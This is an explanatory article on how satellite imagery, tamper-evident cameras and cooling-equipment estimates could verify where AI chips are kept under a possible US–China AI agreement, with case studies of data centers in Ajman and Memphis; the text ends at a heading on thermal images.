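# Satellite imagery and tamper-evident cameras for detecting undeclared AI data centers and confirming that chips stay on site

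## What the monitoring has to establish

Researchers have proposed satellite imagery and tamper-evident cameras as ways to check where a country keeps its AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run advanced AI systems. Both are meant for a possible agreement in which rival states, most obviously the United States and China, would limit AI development. Tamper-evident equipment is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspector will find, though it may not prevent the interference.

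No such agreement exists. If one did, each side would have reason to cheat and to fear that the other was cheating, since a state that held back alone could fall behind. Monitoring would naturally start with a list of AI sites and the number of chips in each, which the country under monitoring (the *host*) gives to the foreign government or international body that does the checking (the *inspector*). A site on the list is a *declared* data center. The list can be wrong in two ways. The host may have left off a site, which is then an *undeclared* data center. Or the list may be accurate when the inspector counts the chips but become false later because someone has moved some of them off site.

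### Two questions, two tools

Satellite images can help detect undeclared sites because they can cover a whole country, including places the host never mentioned. They are much weaker evidence of whether declared chips have moved, since they show a building's roof and the machinery around it, which may look the same after a tenth of the chips are gone. Cameras fixed inside a declared building can record anyone who carries a chip out, but they reveal nothing about other sites.

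The two questions are connected through the supply of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding capacity that already exists outside them. They argue that if inspectors manage the second job, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. This holds only as long as chips stay where inspectors counted them. If a host declares a million chips and 1 percent are removed unseen, the missing 10,000 are enough to fill a sizeable undeclared data center.

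Nuclear inspections show the risk of answering only one of the questions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of systems for checking whether states are secretly building nuclear weapons. An early version focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Other states discovered the weapons programs behind those facilities, or the governments running the programs gave them up, before any produced a weapon. But Iraq came close, which led governments to strengthen the inspections considerably.

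Of the eight proposals for AI that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include both.

Neither satellite imagery nor tamper-evident cameras show what the chips are computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run as separate violations, and a host could carry out an unauthorized training run inside a fully declared data center. Evidence about location is still useful in that case, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can check what they are computing.

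### Why chips, and why they need so much power

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, describes an AI data center as a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. These buildings differ from other data centers in how much computation they do. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 on a single 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. Developers reduce the time to weeks or months by running many fast chips at once, placed close together and connected by high-speed links.

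Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven, and turns nearly all of it into heat. Tens of thousands of these chips in one place need a factory-scale power supply and equipment to remove the heat around the clock. At modern AI sites this cooling equipment is usually outside the building or on its roof, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so it is visible in satellite images.

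The largest sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI put the leading data centers of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and xAI's Colossus 2 at 1.4 million in 2026. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100, a unit used to compare sites that hold different chips. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by adding up the peak speed of all its chips, in 8-bit operations per second, and dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15.

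An agreement that limited only software, meaning the trained models, would be hard to verify because software is easy to hide. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that anyone who holds a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can copy them without detection. Large training runs, by contrast, need specialized chips in quantities that leave a physical and logistical trail. Each chip can be in only one place at a time, and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

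Chips are easier to count than software, but they are still hard to count. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and found that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which building it is in. A missing chip is hard to find because, from any distance, it looks like part of an ordinary computer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

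### Converting chips to megawatts

Satellites give evidence about buildings and their power supply, while an agreement would set its limits in chips or computing. Moving between the two takes a conversion. *Facility power* is the electricity a whole site can draw, in megawatts (MW), including cooling and other overhead:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × site overhead

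Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same box as the AI chips. Nvidia lists peak power of 10.2 kilowatts for its standard server with eight H100s. The chips account for 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 kilowatts of that, so the overhead factor is 10.2 / 5.6, or about 1.82. Site overhead covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a PUE of 1.14, the average for specialized AI data centers in the United States in 2023. The total is then 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1.45 kilowatts for each H100.

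A useful rule of thumb is therefore 1.0 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 10,000 H100s need roughly 10 to 15 MW, and 100,000 need roughly 100 to 150 MW.

The bottom of the range comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is too little power for 10,000 actual H100s at full load. Nvidia's server peaks at 1.28 kilowatts per chip before any cooling, and SMC, a vendor that runs such servers, measured an average of 9.5 kilowatts per server, or 1.19 per chip. The figure makes more sense for newer hardware. Epoch AI uses a trend in which chips deliver 1.26 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, computing per watt doubles in three years, which halves the power needed for each H100-equivalent.

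Some published estimates also lie above the range. Spheron, another vendor, gives 1.76 MW for 1,000 H100s, or 1.76 kilowatts per chip. Its server figure is almost the same as Nvidia's, and nearly all of the difference from 1.45 kilowatts comes from assuming a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.14. Both values are defensible, because 1.14 is a yearly average for efficient sites and 1.4 fits an ordinary site, or one working at its peak on a hot day. For Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI calculated that a site needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips. It multiplied a server factor of 1.53, a factor of 1.14 for network switches and other shared equipment, and a peak PUE of 1.4. Applied to a 700-watt chip, the result is 1.7 kilowatts, though the factor describes a different generation of server.

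| Estimate | Site overhead (PUE) | Kilowatts per H100 | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, round figure | not separated | 1.0 | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Epoch AI, from Nvidia's H100 server | 1.14 | 1.45 | 14.5 MW | 145 MW |
| Epoch AI's GB200 factor applied to an H100 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 17 MW | 170 MW |
| Spheron | 1.4 | 1.76 | 17.6 MW | 176 MW |

Assuming the low end, 1.0 kilowatts per H100, makes an inspector least likely to undercount chips. At that figure, a site with 100 MW of facility power holds about 100,000 H100s, compared with 67,000 at 1.5 kilowatts and 57,000 at Spheron's figure. The age of the chips can matter more than any of these overheads. If the same site holds chips three years newer than the H100, and they follow Epoch AI's trend, the rule gives roughly 130,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

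### With and without the host's consent

States already monitor one another by satellite without permission. Arms-control negotiators call such methods *national technical means*, and Wasil and colleagues borrow the term for anything an inspector can do with little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Baker writes that under some nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, satellites (and presumably spies) were each side's only check on the other's deployed weapons. Private groups can now do some of this monitoring too. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site, according to Wasil and colleagues. An agreement can still make satellite monitoring easier, for instance through a promise not to interfere with the satellites, as in the START nuclear treaties.

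Unlike satellites, cameras inside a building can be installed only if the host lets inspectors in. The host must also tolerate foreign equipment near machines that hold valuable commercial and military secrets. States have accepted comparable intrusions before, including surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. But a host can later withdraw its permission and unplug the cameras, although doing so would itself be informative. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, and that inspectors could presume it hides a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

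Satellite monitoring can begin before any agreement exists and continue after one collapses, but cameras depend on the agreement they support.

### Where the proposals came from

The current proposals go back to two papers from 2023. In Shavit's design, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model held in their memory, developers would keep records of each training run, and governments would track the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Baker, in a companion study, examined how nuclear inspectors had handled similar problems. In an appendix, Baker sketches how inspectors could verify a state's account of its AI chips, including how they might detect attempts to move chips to undeclared locations or to run them there.

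Satellites became more prominent in 2024, when Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods and put remote sensing, in visible light and infrared, first among those that need no consent. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart made the simplest camera proposal: inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that the chips stayed there. They thought this was technically feasible immediately but politically difficult. Baker and colleagues were less favorable to satellites in 2025, ranking satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use both inventories of chips at consolidated sites and satellite and aerial surveillance to look for undeclared sites.

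### What the law requires in December 2026

No law or international agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require either tool for AI data centers. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are holding talks. In September 2026 they agreed on what Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called a safety channel, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reported a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that commitment does not cover where chips are kept. During the same visit, Trump spoke against global AI regulation while Xi urged coordination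 on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European experts, still describes practical verification arrangements as needing further research and testing.

American export law is closer to the subject because it also aims to prevent chips from being diverted. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires sellers to get a license to supply advanced chips to certain data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. They also need a license to ship such chips to several countries where the US government fears diversion (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

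The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and require some way of verifying where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. The March 2026 version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), permits "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several mechanisms. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence beforehand. Congressional leaders were considering adding the bill and two others on chips to the annual defense act, and on December 3 the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*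 (2026). Even if the bill passes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could satisfy it without any inspections.

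## Recognising a data center in ordinary satellite images

Anyone can buy satellite images of a data center. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, set up a satellite imagery unit in 2001 (Pabian, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, 2015). The most detailed public guide to interpreting satellite images of AI sites appears to be *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the imagery analyst Christina Krawec, published by the Federation of American Scientists on May 12, 2026.

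The guide covers *hyperscale* data centers, by which Krawec means those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW. At 1.0 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, a 50 MW site holds roughly 33,000 to 50,000 H100s. A site with only 10,000 might fit inside an existing commercial or industrial building, where many of the signs described below could be missing.

### What satellites can see, and how often

Optical satellites record sunlight reflected from the ground in visible and near-infrared light. Many take a sharp black-and-white image and a coarser color one. The provider combines them into an image that looks like a color photograph, with the fine detail coming from the black-and-white image. On WorldView-3, one of the sharpest commercial satellites, the black-and-white pixels are 31 cm wide and the color pixels 1.24 m (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021, *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*).

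Resolution is the width on the ground of one pixel. The area a pixel covers grows with the square of its width, so one 10 m pixel covers the same ground as about 1,100 pixels of 30 cm. An object has to be several pixels wide before an analyst can tell what it is. For scale, the table uses a large cooling fan, 5.5 m across, of the kind that Epoch AI identified at a Google data center in Omaha.

| Resolution | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
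|---|---|---|
| 10 m | less than 1 | Cleared land, new roads, the outlines of large buildings |
| 1 m | 5 or 6 | Separate buildings, fences, vehicles, large equipment as plain blocks |
| 50 cm | 11 | Substations, gas turbines, rows of generators, cooling towers with their fans |
| 30 cm | 18 | Roof vents, overhead power lines, many of the smaller fans on chillers |

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m resolution. Images at about 30 cm have been on sale since 2014, when the United States began letting its companies sell images as fine as 25 cm. Pabian's claim that 30 cm imagery shows building vents, power lines and manhole covers comes from advertising by the company that operated WorldView-3, though the sample images are sharp enough to tell a sedan from a station wagon.

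Krawec puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the price of a single recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. That is cheap for a government checking a list of addresses, but the cost adds up over larger areas. Even at $15 per square kilometer, covering a city of 1,000 square kilometers costs $15,000 each time. Google Earth also has free high-resolution images, but they come from an archive and users can't choose the date.

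How often a satellite can photograph a place depends on how much detail is needed. By 2021, according to Glaser and Niemeyer, groups of small satellites were photographing the entire planet every day. One such group, run by Planet Labs, had a resolution of 3 m when Pabian described it. The sharpest satellites cover much less ground. WorldView-3 photographs a strip 13 km wide, so someone has to decide where to point it. Images can follow quickly once a target is chosen. SynMax, a company that monitors energy and technology sites by satellite, compared images of an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) taken on March 1 and March 2, 2026, to look for damage from missile strikes.

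In the same review, SynMax could not assess an Iranian gas site after February 28 because of cloud. Optical sensors can't see through cloud or smoke, and in very rainy regions the wait for a clear image can be long. A delay of a few weeks does little harm when monitoring a building that takes more than a year to build. It matters far more for brief events, such as a truck leaving with a load of chips, which could easily happen between two images even under a clear sky.

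Sellers can also withhold images. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) reports that American companies restricted access to pictures of the Middle East for much of 2026 under pressure from the US government. An international inspectorate that bought its images might have this problem, though a state with its own satellites would not.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through most cloud. The best commercial ones have a resolution of about 25 cm in their sharpest mode. Radar can also reveal security fences that vegetation hides from an optical sensor. But radar images need different processing and training to interpret than optical images do, and Krawec lists radar monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research. For now, its most obvious use is following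 construction through a cloudy season.

### The parts that show from above

The largest part of a data center is the *data hall*, the building that holds the chips. It usually has a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or another pale color to reflect heat. The outline of a large hall is visible at 10 m resolution, but a sharper picture of the building alone doesn't help much, because warehouses and factories look similar. The ground around the building helps distinguish them. A data hall normally has cooling equipment in a yard beside it or on its roof. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

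Electricity arrives through a *substation*, which changes the voltage of power from the grid and distributes it around the site. In the United States this is typically a flat gray lot with box-shaped transformers, steel frames and metal bars, all recognizable at 50 cm resolution. A *switchyard*, which reroutes power without changing its voltage, looks much the same but generally has no transformers. Even a correctly identified substation can mislead an analyst, because it may serve the factory next door. Some substations are also indoors. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, this keeps the equipment cool. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, where the only clue is the cables coming out of it.

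Some sites generate their own power, usually with *gas turbines*. From above, the turbines' exhaust stacks look like circles next to square gray air filters, and the units stand in rows facing the same way. Images at 50 cm resolution are sharp enough to count the turbines. Analysts may confuse them with backup generators, which are smaller. Analysts can infer little about a site's power use from a lack of visible turbines, since the site may draw all its power from the grid or from a power plant some distance away.

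*Backup generators*, most of them diesel, take over if the main supply fails. They are long, thin, pale boxes in evenly spaced rows close to the data hall, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. An analyst needs a resolution of about 50 cm to pick them out. Even then they look a lot like shipping containers, so their regular spacing along the wall of the hall is the best evidence of what they are.

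The remaining equipment removes heat. *Cooling towers*, which serve water-cooled systems, are rectangular blocks topped with large round fans that are clear at 50 cm resolution. *Air-cooled chillers*, which blow air across coils of refrigerant, are boxes with a grid of much smaller fans on top. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. Seeing the fans distinctly usually takes a resolution of 30 cm or better. In a coarser image they blur together, and the chiller can be mistaken for a generator. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so they don't show in satellite images.

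Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a large error in an estimate of a data center's power capacity. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had identified the right building and correctly seen that it had cooling equipment, so the mistake mattered only for the power estimate.

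Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because none of them is conclusive alone. A hospital has backup generators, and a chemical plant may well have cooling towers and its own substation. Looking for the combination works for most modern AI sites but misses some designs. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat in the same space.

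Nuclear monitoring has a longer record of this kind of error. Pabian's examples include a cotton textile plant in Syria that was suspected of being a uranium enrichment facility, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel. In both cases the suspicious feature was real but had an innocent explanation.

Correctly identifying a data center doesn't show most of what is inside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from the images. Krawec accepts that optical images can't show chips, but defends them for the narrower purpose of checking visible infrastructure and making broad estimates of capacity. I don't think these positions are far apart.

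### Why building work shows more than operation

Data centers are easiest to interpret in satellite images while they are being built. Krawec divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of the cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and starts it up. An analyst who knows this order can estimate how far along a project is.

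Much of this doesn't need expensive imagery. Epoch AI uses free Sentinel-2 pictures to work out when land was cleared and buildings appeared, and saves sharper commercial images for details such as cooling units. For example, its page *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to around June 9, 2025. An image from November 16 showed both partly built, with no clear sign that work on any others had started. Images can also show a pause in construction, such as the one on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

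Satellites have plenty of time to photograph a data center being built. Most data centers need 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Even if only 12 of those months involve visible work and clouds block the view nine days in ten, a satellite that passes every day would get about 36 clear views.

For part of that time, the inside of the building is also open to the sky. Krawec suggests that an analyst could use images of the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks (server cabinets) a hall will contain. This would be valuable to an inspector because the number of racks indicates the number of chips much more directly than anything visible later. However, neither of the guide's case studies includes such an estimate.

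Once the roof is on and the equipment is in place, very little changes in satellite images. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are probably there, but a half-finished site has staff too. Construction doesn't show that a site is idle, because operators often expand a data center while it is running. Analysts therefore tend to use other sensors to find out whether a site has started up. For instance, SynMax flew drones with thermal cameras over two data center campuses in Virginia in December 2025 and corrected its records where they didn't match the heat readings.

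Inspectors can use archived satellite images to see how a building was constructed, even after it is finished. These images are often cheaper and easier to get than new ones. Inspectors verifying an agreement signed in 2027 could examine pictures of foundations laid in 2025, provided a satellite photographed them at a useful resolution.

### Ajman: checking a company's announcements

Krawec's first case study compares satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, with what its builder, Khazna Data Centers, said about it. Khazna announced the project on October 15, 2024. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in total, on a site of 100,000 square meters. The site would cover only about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image.

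That was enough to confirm Khazna's first claim, that construction had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

Satellite images contradict the second claim, which Khazna made on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of the data center were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site. Work could have advanced in the 18 days between that image and the statement, but later images show foundation work still under way on May 28 and June 10. On August 22, the metal frame was only nearing completion and part of the foundation was still exposed.

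The main uncertainty is what Khazna meant by "steel structures". Krawec acknowledges that the company may have used the term differently, and an image can't settle this. An agreement that set construction milestones would have to define them by features visible in satellite images, such as a finished roof.

The images were also a better guide to the schedule than Khazna's first announcement. Khazna originally said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, within 15 months, which is faster than the usual 18 to 30. By April 2025 it expected to complete an initial phase in December 2026. Images showed the roof well advanced by November 13, 2025, after the original date had passed.

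### Colossus: counting substations and turbines

The second case study is xAI's Colossus, a working site in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 200,000 AI chips. An image from October 19, 2025, shows three substations. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had labeled two of them on a satellite picture in July 2024, the northeastern one as an existing 8 MW substation and the northwestern one as a planned 150 MW substation. The third substation, to the southeast, is about the same size as the northwestern one, so Krawec inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

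This adds up to 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW, 142 of it from the new northwestern substation, and that it expected to supply another 150 MW that fall through a substation then under construction. The planned total was therefore 300 MW, which makes the estimate less than 3 percent too high. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 300 MW would run 200,000 to 300,000 H100s, which is consistent with the number of chips at the site.

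The match is less impressive than it looks. The estimate worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation on the same site. The utility had also announced the figure being estimated five months before the image was taken. An inspector looking at an undeclared site abroad would have neither figure and would have to guess a substation's capacity from its size and equipment alone.

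The turbines are a better example of pictures revealing something a company had not disclosed. xAI began running gas turbines at the site in 2024. On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 of them, when xAI had applied for permits for 15 (*New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, 2025). Krawec writes that xAI had received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this seems to be a mistake. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI did not apply until the following winter, and that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2, 2025, when the county health department approved 15.

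*xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reported that 24 turbines were still on site when the permit was granted. The satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, and Krawec concludes that xAI was by then keeping within its limit.

The photographs that revealed the 35 turbines were taken from an airplane, which an inspector could not fly over another country without permission. Krawec argues that a satellite image would have revealed them just as well. That is plausible, because the October satellite image was sharp enough to count 12 turbines, but nobody appears to have tested this on the larger group. Counting turbines also doesn't show which ones are running. The Law Center also had thermal images, which showed that xAI had been operating more than 30, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

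The lower turbine count at Colossus does not reflect xAI's power supply elsewhere. By June 2026, a gas plant in Mississippi that powers the company's AI products had at least 57 turbines, according to the NAACP and environmental groups quoted in *Musk's xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Someone who watched only the Memphis site could have wrongly concluded that the company was cutting back.

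### What two known sites cannot test

In both case studies, Krawec already knew where the site was. Khazna had publicized its project, and the Memphis utility had published a map of the substations. The studies therefore show that an analyst can check claims about a site once its location is known. They don't measure how many data centers an analyst would find in unlabeled images of a whole province, or how many warehouses the analyst would mistake for data centers. Krawec is doubtful about finding data centers this way, and warns that even hyperscale buildings may look too generic to identify without knowing where they are.

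Neither company tried to disguise its building from satellites. The list of visible features comes mainly from American sites run by leading AI developers, with a few examples from abroad. Data centers in China may look different even when nobody is hiding them. There was also no blind test, in which a second analyst labels the same images without knowing what the first one found. The Colossus annotations come from Epoch AI's collection, which Krawec had helped prepare.

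## Estimating power, chips and activity from cooling equipment and heat

Cooling equipment has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it, so a company that plans to run 200 MW of computers has to install at least 200 MW of cooling. Analysts can measure this equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the site can use and how many chips it can run.

This estimate is a maximum. Telling whether the site is running at all requires a sign of activity, most obviously heat.

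### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling, because a fan on a cooling tower removes far more heat than one of the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. An analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans and the area each unit covers. Epoch AI converts these measurements into cooling capacity with statistical models fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model.

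Two formulas turn cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the power that the computing equipment can draw. Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so a site needs somewhat more cooling than its computers alone need, and the cooling overhead corrects for this. Peak PUE is the PUE at full power, which tends to be higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

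One of Epoch AI's examples is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Google, so 1.1 is a reasonable value. The building's IT power is then 210.5 / 1.1, or about 191 MW, and its facility power is 191 × 1.2, or about 230 MW.

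If capacity is proportional to fan area, misjudging the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one 30 cm pixel changes the capacity estimate by only about 11 percent. Missing one of the seven towers would lower it by 14 percent.

### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides IT power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the other computing equipment:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

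For Nvidia's H100 server, the server overhead is again about 1.82, and the IT overhead, for network switches and other shared equipment, is 1.14. (The average PUE used earlier is also 1.14, but it measures something different.) Each H100 needs 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, so 191 MW could run about 132,000 of them.

At the rule of thumb of 1.0 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the same building would hold 153,000 to 230,000 H100s. This estimate is higher because the rule includes less power for networking and for cooling on hot days.

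Google's building holds Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, rather than H100s, and the image doesn't show which generation they are. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that companies install chips about three months after buying them. It would assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025.

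That assumption greatly affects the result. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,290 per megawatt. The building with seven towers would have the computing power of 161,000 H100s at the first ratio and 438,000 at the second, although its cooling towers could look exactly the same in both cases.

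### How accurate the estimates are

A permit for the Omaha building provides a check on the first step. It lists the cooling towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove 211.7 MW. The estimate from the image was less than 1 percent below that.

The standard conversion assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C (10°F) in the tower. If the water cooled by half as much at the same flow, the tower would remove half the heat. Because of conditions like these, Epoch AI warns that true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The permit therefore confirms that the analysts judged the equipment's size correctly, but it doesn't show how much electricity the building uses.

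Errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. When it could compare against another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

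These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, which reduced the largest error. Some of the reference figures are themselves estimates. A fairer test would use new sites and have analysts give their estimates before seeing the metered power.

For the Omaha building, the two margins of error would have these effects:

| True value compared with the estimate | IT power | Facility power | H100s it could run |
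|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 96 MW | 115 MW | 66,000 |
| 1.4 times lower | 137 MW | 164 MW | 94,000 |
| Equal | 191 MW | 230 MW | 132,000 |
| 1.4 times higher | 268 MW | 322 MW | 184,000 |
| Double | 383 MW | 459 MW | 263,000 |

Even with the smaller margin, a host could declare 100,000 H100s in this building, install 150,000 and remain within the error of the estimate. The method can distinguish a very large data center from a medium-sized one, but it isn't precise enough to verify a declared number of chips.

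The range for Colossus is wider. Krawec, in the Federation of American Scientists guide, reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave about 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that is 133,000 to 333,000 chips. The site has about 200,000, which is within the range, but the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. The published figure leaves out xAI's gas turbines because it covers only the power that the local utility planned to supply.

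Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including direct reports of capacity and estimates from the cooling equipment and chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Much of this evidence exists because American companies publicize their projects and local governments publish permits. An inspector could not count on having such information for an undeclared site.

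The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Small sites also have few fans to count. Ten thousand H100s need about 14.5 MW of IT power, and a single fan of the size used in Omaha could remove nearly all of the heat.

### How far this answers Heim and Pilz

Epoch AI's results address Heim and Pilz's objection better for power than for the type and number of chips. At large sites with visible cooling, power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

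However, this is an estimate of capacity, and Heim and Pilz were concerned with consumption. Krawec notes that an image can't show how fast the fans are turning. A photograph of the Omaha building taken while it was shut down could look much the same as one taken while it was running. Epoch AI says that the data centers it covers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If that holds for the Omaha building, it would average between 138 and 184 MW.

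The objection about chip type still stands. Epoch AI gets the type from sales data and the owner's identity, and an inspector may have neither for a secret site. Estimating the number of chips requires knowing their type, so the objection about chip count is only partly answered.

A power estimate also doesn't show that a building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but an ordinary data center can still need a lot of cooling.

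An inspector who doesn't know which chips a site uses can still calculate the most computing it could do with its estimated power, by assuming it uses the most efficient AI chip in production. If this maximum is below the agreement's limit even after allowing for error, the inspector can give the site lower priority. If it is above the limit, the site may still comply with the agreement, and the inspector would need a visit or other evidence to find out. The maximum rises whenever a more efficient chip comes out, so inspectors would have to recalculate it for old sites as well as new ones.

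### What thermal images measure

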